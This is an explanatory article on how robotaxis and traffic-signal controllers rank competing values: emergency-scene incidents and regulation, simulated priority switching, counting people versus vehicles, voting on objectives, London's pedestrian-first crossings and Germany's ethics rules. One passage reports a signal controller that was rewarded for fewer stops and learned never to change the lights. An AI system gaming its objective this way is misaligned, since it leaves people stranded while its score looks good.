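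California drivers must treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop, so they stop and then take turns going through. A robotaxi also has to stop first and then go without a green light, which may not come for hours.

A company's robotaxis all run much the same software, so a rule that makes one of them wait when a traffic signal is out could make all of them wait at once across a whole district, whereas one nervous human driver holds up a single lane. A remote operator can help one stuck car, but remote help may not work when hundreds of cars need it within the same few minutes. A designer who tests only one car at one junction could easily miss these problems.

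Emergency crews have had the same problem on ordinary days. Officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymo's cars sometimes freeze, block stations and ignore hand signals, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car and move it, according to ZURB's company blog post *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*. One happened during the response to a mass shooting, and in another the car blocked crews on their way to a gas explosion.

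On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, listed cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison denied that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use that term when a system works as intended but its design is not good enough. Exponent likewise found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car.

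Morrison told developers that their cars must support first responders and get out of their way. In doing so, a public authority ranked the lives at stake in an emergency above the robotaxi's trip. The rule needs exceptions, though, because Cruise's car was getting out of the way when it dragged the woman along the street.

The letter names no companies or incidents and sets no measurable standard, such as how quickly a car must clear a path. It asks developers to present solutions at meetings by the end of July. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) notes that NHTSA specified no penalties, although Morrison said the agency would keep using its enforcement powers.

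Hawkins (2024), in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test*, reported that an independent evaluation found the cars able to detect emergency vehicles and respond to hand signals from traffic police. The later complaints do not prove the evaluation wrong, because cars that respond correctly in most encounters may still fail often enough, across a large fleet, to trouble emergency crews. To detect this problem, a test would need to measure how often the cars fail, including at crowded scenes where several signals conflict.

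### What crash rates leave out

Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gave the figure in December 2025 while announcing a recall over cars that illegally passed school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If the figure is right, replacing human drivers with robotaxis could prevent many injuries, and a regulator should be slow to give up that benefit.

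The figure is the company's own, and public totals are not enough to check it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, automated-vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, and Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Dividing the crashes by the miles would not give a valid crash rate, because the crashes involve several companies and the two periods differ. The crash total also doesn't separate a scratched bumper from a serious injury, or a crash the robotaxi caused from one in which another driver hit it. A fair check would compare injury crashes of the same severity, on similar streets, for robotaxis and human drivers.

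Small numbers also make injury rates hard to estimate. The October 2023 collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. For one injury in five million miles, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million. Waymo has driven much further, so its record can support firmer conclusions, but a rare kind of emergency may still appear only a few times in it.

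Even an accurate crash rate would miss much of the harm that Morrison described, because it wouldn't count a patient who died after a robotaxi delayed an ambulance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers injure 12 pedestrians over some distance, while robotaxis injure one and delay 50 ambulances. The robotaxis prevent 11 pedestrian injuries. If one delay in ten seriously harms a patient, they cause five serious harms, which is still fewer than they prevent, assuming the injuries are equally grave. If one delay in four harms a patient, they cause 12.5, which is more than they prevent. Companies and regulators would need to record delays to emergency crews, and what happened to the patients, before anyone could make this calculation with real numbers.

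A good average safety record also does not show that the cars respond well to emergencies. Waymo could keep its low rate of pedestrian injuries and still program its cars to let ambulances through. The average matters more when a regulator is considering taking the cars off the road, since human drivers would then make many of the same trips.

### Failing to recognise a scene and ranking it wrongly

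A car cannot give priority to an emergency that it has not recognised, however well it ranks values, and better cameras will not correct a bad ranking. Engineers can often tell whether recognition or ranking failed by replaying the recorded scene in simulation with the correct description supplied. If the car then does the right thing, recognition was at fault. By this test, the Cruise car's main failure after impact was in recognition, since its software could already keep it in place after some collisions.

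The fault behind a spring 2026 Waymo recall looks more like one of priority than of detection. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The software may have given too little weight to the danger of the water, or too much to the risk of stopping in fast traffic. The first incident, on 20 April, involved an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit.

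Other failures are harder to classify as errors of priority or of recognition. In April 2026, Waymo recorded six events in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives the cause as wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

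That "and/or" is an unusually direct admission that a car may have had its priorities in the wrong order. A planner that ranks swerving away from a nearby vehicle above staying out of a coned-off lane will usually be right, but in a work zone the swerve may take the car towards people on foot with no barrier to protect them.

Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better and ranks them higher against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. This last change prioritises caution under uncertainty, and similar reasoning would have kept the Cruise car still. Recognition will always be imperfect, so designers have to choose what the car does when detection is uncertain. Slowing down causes some delay each time there turns out to be no construction zone, and on a freeway it may also surprise the driver behind.

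The new software did not prevent trouble during a traffic break, in which police cars swerve between lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In November 2026, two California Highway Patrol cars began one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A Waymo car tried to pass them in the fast lane and, when an officer swerved, tried to go around. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, asks whether Waymo's cars recognise police cars only when their lights are flashing.

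Going around the patrol car was a reasonable way to avoid a collision if the software had classified it as an ordinary car with an erratic driver, but badly wrong if the software had identified it as a police car closing the road. The video of the incident shows what the robotaxi did but not how its software classified the patrol cars. Waymo's internal records might show whether the software failed to recognize the police or recognized them and gave them too little priority.

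The DMV suspended Waymo's driverless freeway operations in California from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Barmann reports that the DMV cited the traffic break and an earlier construction-zone incident, and judged the previous restrictions and repairs inadequate. Waymo attributed the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

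Waymo had dealt with ramp closures in April and cones in the summer, but in November its car met a police traffic break. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had to recall software over driving into heavy smoke at a fire scene, according to the newsletter *Mid-Summer News*. Fixing the software for each kind of scene after a failure is useful, but it doesn't cover the next kind. A more general rule might help, such as slowing down and keeping back whenever other vehicles behave in a way the software cannot interpret, but it would also make robotaxis stop more often, sometimes in front of an ambulance.

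### Letting officials give the orders

If a car cannot reliably tell what an emergency scene requires, officials there could direct it. California's new rules require robotaxi companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic geofencing request marking an area that a company's cars must leave or avoid within two minutes. A company that ignores such a request may have its permit restricted or suspended, and police can cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports.

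These rules shift the job of ranking values from the planner and the company to officials. Once officials have marked an area, neither the planner nor the company weighs a passenger's trip against the emergency. The officials' request also works even if the car fails to recognise smoke or flares.

Two minutes is quick enough to keep more cars away from a house fire that will burn for an hour, but slow for an ambulance already stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. At 40 km/h, the ambulance could travel 1.3 kilometres in that time. The car at the front of the queue therefore still has to detect the siren and move by itself. A car should not respond to a request to leave by driving off when someone is trapped beneath it, so even an official order needs an exception that the car or a remote operator can recognise.

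Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis blocked first responders there. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will oversee their fleets more closely, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Crews can learn from such a plan whom to call and how to move a stopped car, but the plan does less to ensure that the car makes way before anyone calls.

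National standards may eventually test the driving itself. NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. *Mid-Summer News* reports that NHTSA is aiming for driving tests by 2028. US law requires such standards to be objective, which will be difficult for emergency scenes. A test can measure whether a car pulls aside within a set number of seconds of detecting a siren, but it is harder to write one that covers all the situations in which the car should stay where it is.

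### A simulated car that hears a siren

A planner that changes its priorities at an emergency scene needs a way to switch between orders of priority. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a car that does this when it detects a siren. The researchers first ask how law affects a rational person's choices. They prefer the view that people hold several orders of preference at once and the law helps determine which one applies. The alternatives are that a law changes what people want, or what they expect to happen if they act on those wants.

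Their model uses active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers while avoiding ambiguous ones. Like Thornton's crosswalk controller, the agent tracks probabilities for facts it cannot observe directly. For each plan, it calculates a quantity G, which combines how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones with how ambiguous the resulting observations would be. The agent favours plans with a low G.

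An ordinary model of this type has one list of preferences, C(outcome). Constant and colleagues use C(outcome, context), so the strength of a preference can depend on whether there is an emergency.

The simulated car starts in the left lane and can move through four positions: the start, a decision point, the line between the lanes, and the right lane. A full line means it should stay in its lane, and a dashed line means it may cross. Other drivers honk if it crosses a full line. The car always has a preference against being honked at. Its preference for reaching the right lane is mild in normal conditions and much stronger in an emergency, when moving right lets the emergency vehicle pass.

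At a solid line in normal conditions, the car stays in its lane because the dislike of honking outweighs the mild preference for the right lane. In an emergency, the siren strengthens the preference for the right lane enough that the car crosses, though the norm against crossing keeps the same force. Because these preferences are weighed against each other rather than ranked in strict priority, a strong enough dislike of honking would keep the car in its lane even with an ambulance behind it.

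The researchers ran seven conditions, each with ten decisions.

| Line | Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Stayed in its lane |
| Full | Yes | Crossed, despite honking |
| Dashed | No | Crossed |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed, with growing confidence |
| Full, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed |
| Full, then dashed | Yes | Crossed while the line was still full |
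| Full, then dashed | Starts later | Crossed, after hesitating slightly longer |

Without a siren, the car's confidence in its plan was low even when the plan was right. Constant and colleagues see this as useful vigilance, because an agent that is certain there is no emergency would ignore a siren when one sounded. They suggest that a coloured roof light could show the car's confidence to other drivers.

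In the model, the car's response depends heavily on whether it recognizes the emergency. The car starts with a 12.5% estimate of an emergency. It expects to hear a siren 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing one siren raises the estimate to 50%, and a second independent observation raises it to 87.5%. A car with a worse microphone, or one that started out nearly certain there was no emergency, would need to hear the siren for longer before it moved.

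The simulation shows that a single planner can keep two sets of priorities and switch between them at the right moment. The researchers wrote both sets themselves and chose the values to illustrate the method, so the simulation does not test which priorities are right. They describe the result as a purpose-built module for one task. They add that a car could instead learn its preferences from observed behaviour, including how strictly people in a given country follow traffic rules. Such a car would also learn the habits of drivers who are slow to make way for ambulances.

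The model leaves out most of what went wrong in San Francisco and on the freeways. Its car detects a siren only as on or off, with some error, whereas Morrison's list includes smoke, flares and cones, and the traffic break on Interstate 280 may have come with no flashing lights. In the model, the car always responds to an emergency by moving right. On a real street, it would need to stay put if a person were trapped under it and keep back during a police traffic break, so it needs more than one emergency setting and has to tell which one applies.

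Honking is also the worst consequence the simulated car can face for crossing the line. No vehicle or cyclist occupies the right lane, and nobody can get hurt. Constant and colleagues accept that a real car might cause a crash by giving way, but say the crash could be explained by what a law-abiding, rational human would have done. A careful human driver would look for traffic before moving over, though, and the model includes no traffic in that lane for the car to detect.

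## Traffic signals that divide time between vehicles and pedestrians

Robotaxis meet emergency scenes only occasionally, but a traffic signal has to choose between groups of road users in every cycle of its lights, because a green light for one group means a red light for another. The controller, the computer that sets the lights, ranks people through what it measures, even if nobody wrote a ranking down.

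### What the controller measures

According to *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), SCOOT and SCATS are the best-established systems for adjusting signals to traffic and together control more than 60,000 intersections. Their exact workings are trade secrets, but published accounts show that both rely mainly on the degree of saturation, the share of green time that vehicles use. If g is the green time and W is the part vehicles don't use, the degree of saturation is (g − W)/g, so a 30-second green with 6 unused seconds has a degree of saturation of 0.8.

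The approach with the highest score gets more green time. If the highest score in the network exceeds 0.925, the whole cycle gets longer. The formula does not include pedestrians, though a longer cycle will often make them wait longer.

Researchers who train signal controllers by trial and error can choose what to reward, and most reward vehicle movement. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several intersections and found only two whose reward formula included pedestrians. The others used measures such as queues, delay, speed and the number of vehicles that got through.

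Safety requirements usually set fixed limits on signal timing. Conflicting movements never get a green light together, for example, and pedestrians get a minimum time to cross. The controller reduces delay within those limits, much as a planner with a risk threshold does.

The limits themselves contain value judgements. US guidance calculates the time needed to clear a crosswalk by dividing its length by an assumed walking speed. At 3.5 feet per second, a 32-foot (9.8-metre) crosswalk gets about 9 seconds, after a walk signal of at least 7 seconds. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second and sets off as the walk signal ends would still be almost 3 metres from the kerb when the 9 seconds ran out. Giving that person enough time to cross would take nearly 4 more seconds from drivers in every cycle.

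### Counting vehicles and counting people

In this invented example, a signal divides 60 seconds of green in each one-minute cycle between a main road and a side street. Pedestrians cross the main road while the side street has green. Each minute, 12 cars carrying 15 people arrive on the main road. Three cars with one person each, a bus with 24 people and 18 pedestrians arrive on the side street.

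If arrivals are steady and everyone moves off as soon as the light turns green, a group arriving at n per second and facing r seconds of red waits a total of n × r²/2 seconds in each cycle. The combined wait for the two groups is lowest when n × r is the same for both, which happens when green time is divided in proportion to arrivals. That ratio is 12 to 4 when counting vehicles and 15 to 45 when counting people.

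| What the controller counts | Green for main road | Green for side street | Vehicles' waiting per cycle | People's waiting per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 45 seconds | 15 seconds | 90 vehicle-seconds | 788 person-seconds |
| People | 15 seconds | 45 seconds | 210 vehicle-seconds | 338 person-seconds |

The main road would need slightly more than 15 seconds because real queues of cars take time to clear. Even so, changing only what the controller counts almost reverses the green times.

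Zhang and colleagues trained a controller to count people. Its reward at each moment is

r = −(w_veh × people in delayed vehicles + w_ped × waiting pedestrians)

Both weights are 1, and a vehicle counts as delayed if it is moving at less than 5 km/h. They simulated three intersections in Melbourne, with these results for off-peak traffic:

| Controller | Delay per vehicle | Wait per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
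| Fixed times based on vehicle volumes | 166 seconds | 317 seconds |
| Counting people | 98 seconds | 77 seconds |
| CMRM, another learned controller | 156 seconds | 46 seconds |

Both pedestrians and vehicles did better when the controller counted people than when signal times were fixed. Under CMRM, pedestrians did better still, but vehicles did much worse. Zhang and colleagues think their controller favoured vehicles because far more people were travelling in them. Giving each person equal weight can therefore still leave some people waiting longer than others. Adding up waiting times also treats 100 seconds for one person as equal to one second for each of 100 people.

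The same problem arises among drivers, since a controller optimised for efficiency tends to favour a busy main road over its side roads. Riehl and colleagues changed a controller of the SCOOT and SCATS type to also account for the waiting time accumulated on the other approaches. In a simulation of five intersections in Esslingen, Germany, average delay fell from 127 to 114 seconds and the longest delay from 878 to 852 seconds.

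Median delay fell from 138 to 129 seconds for drivers from side roads and from 115 to 98 seconds for drivers from the main road. The gap between the two groups grew from 22 to 31 seconds, although it narrowed on some other measures in the study. Whether the change is an improvement may therefore depend on how much equality matters compared with shorter waits. Riehl and colleagues measured fairness in four ways, including the inequality of delays and the longest delay, but all four cover only people in vehicles.

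Counting people equally also ignores how urgent their trips are. The traffic engineer Miloš Mladenović has proposed giving self-driving vehicles priority levels at intersections, so that people on more urgent trips wait less. In the example above, if one person on the main road were on the way to hospital and counted as 30 people, the main road's share would rise from 15 seconds to about 30. Drivers would have a reason to exaggerate their urgency, so such a scheme needs a way to verify claims or discourage false ones. It would also need a way for people on foot to claim priority, or they would be at a disadvantage again.

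### Learned controllers that include pedestrians

In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for eight signals on a 750-metre campus road in Charlotte, North Carolina. They used Wi-Fi logs and video to estimate demand at 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour. In a simulation with twice that demand, the controller cut the average pedestrian's wait from 6.0 seconds under fixed-time signals to 2.0, and the average vehicle's from 42.6 seconds to 20.5. Removing the signals from crossings between intersections gave pedestrians a similar wait of 2.2 seconds, but left pedestrians and drivers to negotiate who went first.

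For each group, the reward formula multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait and divides by a scaling constant, which is 8 for vehicles and 10 for pedestrians. It then applies an exponential function, so long waits and queues count disproportionately. The researchers describe the constants as "empirically chosen", but the constants also rank a waiting vehicle above a waiting pedestrian. If the longest waits are equal, ten pedestrians count as much as eight vehicles.

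At a mid-block crossing, the formula also divides the vehicles' score by the number of directions they come from, but does not do this for pedestrians. With traffic from two directions, five pedestrians count as much as eight vehicles. Relative to a vehicle, a pedestrian therefore counts twice as much there as at the intersection. This seems to be a by-product of the scaling, though there may be a good case for it.

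In *DeCoR*, Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) returned to the same road and let software choose the crosswalk locations as well as the signal timings. The software replaced seven mid-block crosswalks with four and cut the time pedestrians took to reach the nearest one by 23%. Compared with fixed signal timings, waits fell by 79% for pedestrians and 65% for vehicles.

Each layout loses points equal to the average time pedestrians take to arrive, plus two points per crosswalk. An extra crosswalk is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces that average by at least two units. A person with limited mobility can lose a nearby crossing because the average improves. The score has no term for collisions, although the paper cites US pedestrian deaths as a motivation. Some real pedestrians would probably keep crossing where a crosswalk was removed.

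### A controller that never changed the lights

A controller can also go wrong by minimising something that seems harmless. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulated a junction of two one-way roads. The controller decided every five seconds whether to switch the lights. The researchers trained one version to minimise stops, a proxy for emissions because cars pollute most when they pull away from a standstill.

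This version learned never to switch the signal. Cars on the green road did not stop, and each car on the red road stopped once and then waited forever. Any switch would have made more cars stop, so keeping one road permanently red gave the best possible score.

Korecki and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate network for each objective and let drivers vote on how much each objective counts. Each network estimates the future reward from keeping the lights and from switching them. A function called softmax turns its two estimates into positive ratings, q, that add up to 1. The controller then polls the vehicles on the roads leading into the junction. If v_A of them vote for objective A and v_B for objective B, the weights are:

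- Majority voting: w_A = 1 and w_B = 0 if v_A > v_B, or w_A = 0 and w_B = 1 if v_A < v_B.
- Proportional voting: w_A = v_A/(v_A + v_B) and w_B = v_B/(v_A + v_B).

The combined rating of an action is w_A × q_A + w_B × q_B, and the controller takes the action with the higher rating.

Suppose six waiting drivers vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits. The network for reducing stops gives 0.55 to keeping the current lights and 0.45 to switching them, while the network for reducing waits gives 0.2 and 0.8. Majority voting uses only the first network, so the lights stay as they are. Proportional voting weights each network by its share of the vote. Keeping the lights then scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41 and switching scores 0.59, so they change. The minority's choice wins because its network scores the two options 0.6 apart, while the majority's network scores them only 0.1 apart.

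However, an objective's potential loss depends partly on units. If a designer multiplies all of a network's rewards by ten, the network still rates the same action highest, but softmax makes its ratings more extreme. Measuring waits in seconds instead of minutes could therefore give more influence to drivers who vote for short waits.

The researchers tested six traffic levels, with 100 runs of each. Half the drivers preferred fewer stops and half preferred shorter waits.

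| Controller | Speeds | Stops | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises stops | Similar | Almost none | Extremely long |
| Minimises waits | Similar | Many | Almost none |
| Voting, either method | Similar | In between | In between |

Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six levels and matched it at a fifth. In the heaviest balanced traffic, it produced fewer stops but longer waits. Korecki and colleagues also tried fixed formulas without votes. Adding the two objectives with equal weights again led to very long waits. Multiplying them worked better than voting in light traffic, and voting had an advantage only in heavy traffic.

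The paper motivates the design with drivers who stop caring about emissions once they are stuck at a red light. In the simulation, though, each driver's preference was fixed, and only the mix of drivers at the junction changed. The results therefore don't show how the controller would respond to drivers who change their minds.

### Who votes, and on what

Only vehicles approaching the junction have a vote. This excludes pedestrians, cyclists, residents who breathe the exhaust and patients waiting for an ambulance. With one vote per vehicle, a full bus would count the same as a car with one person in it.

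The ballot includes only drivers' stops and waits, not safety, pedestrians' waiting or access for emergency vehicles. It makes sense to keep safety off the ballot, because a value that nobody voted for would have no weight for the next five seconds. Designers can protect safety with fixed limits instead. Pedestrians' waiting is harder to protect that way because it competes directly with drivers' waiting. Adding it to the ballot would do little good if only drivers could vote. Korecki and colleagues suggest that the public should help choose the objectives.

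### Learning what people value from what they do

Software could also infer people's values from their behaviour, without asking them to vote. Bench-Capon and Modgil looked for a society's values in court decisions and stories. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues instead look for each person's values in that person's choices.

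Their method learns what a value means in a particular setting, expressed as a score for how well each action serves it, and how much weight each person gives to each value. It learns these scores and weights from observed behaviour or from comparisons in which someone prefers one course of action to another. The researchers tested it on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

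Inferring drivers' priorities from their choices could suit traffic signals better than copying their behaviour because, as Korecki and colleagues point out, drivers never demonstrate how to operate a traffic light. But if their choice of route shows how they weigh time against safety, a signal controller could use the same weights.

But as with rankings drawn from court decisions, many sets of weights can fit the same evidence. Suppose a driver regularly takes a route that is three minutes longer but avoids a school. The driver may care about children's safety or may dislike speed bumps, and more trips on the same two routes would not show which. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues encountered a similar problem with correlated values in their route-choice case. If the fastest route always uses the least fuel, choosing it does not show whether the driver wants to save time or fuel.

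Behaviour also depends on the streets people already have. Someone who drives to the shops to avoid a long wait at a pedestrian crossing looks like someone who prefers driving in the data. A signal trained on such data could keep giving pedestrians long waits.

### Combining rankings that disagree

Once software has estimated each person's values, someone must decide how to combine them. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the consensus that is closest to everyone's view. If R_i[j] is the position person i gives to value j, R_S[j] is its position in the consensus and w_i is that person's influence, they minimise

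U_p = [Σ_i Σ_j w_i |R_i[j] − R_S[j]|^p]^(1/p)

The number p determines how much large disagreements matter. At p = 1, the consensus follows the majority, which the researchers call utilitarian. At p = 2, it is the weighted average. As p goes to infinity, it minimises the largest disagreement anyone has with it, which they call egalitarian. The influence weights then no longer affect the result.

Suppose nine people say how much weight a signal should give to pedestrians' waiting, with the rest going to vehicles' delay. Eight say 20% and one says 90%. The consensus is 20% at p = 1, about 28% at p = 2 and 55% at p = infinity. The egalitarian setting, p = infinity, would help pedestrians here only because the dissenter favors them. If eight people said 80% and one driver said 0%, it would cut pedestrians' weight to 40%. Being far from the consensus is different from having a long wait, so an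 egalitarian combination of opinions may produce very unequal waits.

Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the method to a Dutch consultation on energy policy and to a survey covering 34 European countries. They combine people's interpretations of each value as well as their priorities, because people with the same top priority may still disagree about what it requires, as the experts did about overtaking the cyclist.

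The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every method of combining rankings has to give something up. Imagine three equal groups who rank pedestrians' waiting (P), vehicles' delay (V) and stops (S):

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, V, S |
| 2 | V, S, P |
| 3 | S, P, V |

Two groups out of three prefer P to V, two prefer V to S, and two prefer S to P. Majority voting on each pair therefore goes round in a circle and gives no top priority. Arrow's theorem shows that a different voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

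- It turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Averaging people's positions, as Lera-Leri and colleagues' method does at p = 2, violates the third condition. Suppose three people rank P, V, S and two rank V, S, P. The average position of V is 1.6 and that of P is 1.8, so vehicles' delay comes first. If the two people instead rank V, P, S, P's average improves to 1.4 and pedestrians' waiting comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about the order of P and V. Two drivers whose real ranking is V, P, S could therefore put vehicles' delay first by pretending to care more about stops than about pedestrians' waiting.

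The theorem still allows some fair methods. With only two options, as on Korecki and colleagues' ballot, majority voting meets all the conditions if ties count as equal rankings. Majority voting can also avoid circles if people's views vary along a single scale, such as how much weight pedestrians should get. A method can also use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, if there is a fair way to compare that strength between people. Softmax does not provide one, because its ratings depend on the units.

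### London's crossings that stay green for pedestrians

A public authority can also set the order of priority itself. At an ordinary signalled crossing in London, vehicles have a green light until a pedestrian presses a button. In May and June 2021, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, reversed this at 18 crossings. Pedestrians at these crossings have a green light until a detector registers an approaching vehicle. The lights then change after the usual safety interval.

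TfL surveyed how well people obeyed the signals before and after the change, at 16 of the crossings on weekdays and 9 at weekends. Its trial report, *Green Person Authority* (2021), gives these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian green time | 56 more minutes per 12-hour day, on average |
| Pedestrians' total waiting | 1.3 hours less per crossing per day |
| Pedestrians obeying the signal | Up 13% on average |
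| Bus journey times | 9 seconds longer at worst |
| General traffic journey times | 11 seconds longer at worst, 0.1 seconds shorter on average |

If 1,000 people use a crossing in a day, the saving is just under 5 seconds each. The trial had no comparison group, and it took place while traffic was recovering from pandemic restrictions, so other causes may explain part of the change. TfL did not measure cyclists' journey times. The report has no collision figures, so TfL inferred the safety benefit from people's behaviour.

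The new default had so little effect on traffic because it rarely makes vehicles wait. Detectors well ahead of the crossing can turn the light green before a car arrives, so when a pedestrian and a car approach together, the car may not have to slow down. The change mostly gives pedestrians time that no vehicle was using. TfL could therefore make this improvement without deciding whose time matters more, like the driver who passes a broken-down van on an empty road.

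Pedestrians gain less green time where traffic is heavier. Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in 12 hours gained 60 to 120 minutes of pedestrian green time, while busier ones gained 10 to 35 minutes. At some sites, TfL also tried returning the light to pedestrians after a set maximum time, even in continuous traffic. More drivers then ran the red light in five of the survey periods, perhaps because they thought the signal was faulty. TfL dropped the feature.

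Far more cyclists ran the red light on Bishopsgate, a busy cycling route, so TfL switched the new default off there. TfL now allows it only on slower roads with no more than 150 cyclists an hour. Whether pedestrians get priority therefore depends partly on whether drivers and cyclists will respect it.

The technique has spread slowly. *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings* (Ames, 2025) reported 21 sites in operation and a programme for 14 more, but *Car bans coming for 200 more roads outside schools in London* (Lancefield, 2026) gave the number as 18 in May 2026. TfL uses another setting much more widely, in which the pedestrian light turns green as soon as someone presses the button, unless it has been activated in the previous 30 seconds.

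Lancefield counts 472 crossings with this setting, many of them outside schools. These crossings put pedestrians first when there is a conflict, because one person on foot can stop a line of cars at once. The 30-second rule limits how often that can happen, so drivers also get a guaranteed share of the time. The walking plan TfL (2026) announced the same month includes 1,000 new pedestrian crossings by 2031, and officials will have to choose a default for each one that has signals.

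## German law that puts human life first

Unlike Transport for London, which chose its priorities one crossing at a time, Germany has put a ranking into national law for vehicles approved to drive without a driver. If such a vehicle cannot avoid causing harm, the law requires it to put protecting human life first.

The ranking resembles rules from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which published a set of 20 in June 2017. The federal transport minister appointed the commission, and Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

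### People before animals and property

Under the commission's rules, a car that cannot avoid harm must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. If no person would be hurt, the commission ranks highly developed animals above ordinary property because these animals can suffer.

The commission knew that following this order could injure many more people than it saved. A car that spares a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and one that damages the wrong installation could black out a city. The commission adopted the order anyway, because cars cannot yet predict such consequences and a simple rule should prevent harm in most cases. R. M. Hare advised thinking again when a simple principle does not fit, but a car half a second from a tanker has no time to do that.

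The rules also ban any choice between people based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission doubted that anyone could program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several in an emergency acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable. The court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, while an engineer has to decide before they are known.

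One of the commission's examples is a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If software makes the choice, someone else has decided whether the person in the car should die. The commission rejects any duty to sacrifice oneself for others, but it also holds that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not. These principles conflict here, at least if the children count as uninvolved. The commission prefers to avoid such situations through defensive driving, better sensors and better brakes. On this road, that would mean approaching the bend slowly enough to stop.

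### Reducing injuries without offsetting victims

The commission prohibits "offsetting" victims, or treating one person's death as acceptable because it saves others. It cites a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. Sacrificing the innocent people on board would have meant treating them as mere instruments.

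Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". This case differs because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand.

Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of being hit is five in six if the car hits the group and one in six if it hits the single person. Everyone in that position has a reason to want the car to hit as few people as possible.

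But the commission adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. That is hard to achieve in real traffic, because cyclists usually ride alone while people at bus stops stand in groups. If the lone person is a cyclist in nine out of ten emergencies where a car must hit either one person or a group, a car that always hits the smaller number of people will hit the cyclist in 90% of them. A car that chose at random would do so in 45%. Always hitting the smaller number would therefore reduce total injuries but increase the risk to cyclists.

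The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving classed any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, though the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected. The commission did not conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It could not agree on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save. Choosing the fewest deaths seemed reasonable in those cases, but the commission left the matter for further study.

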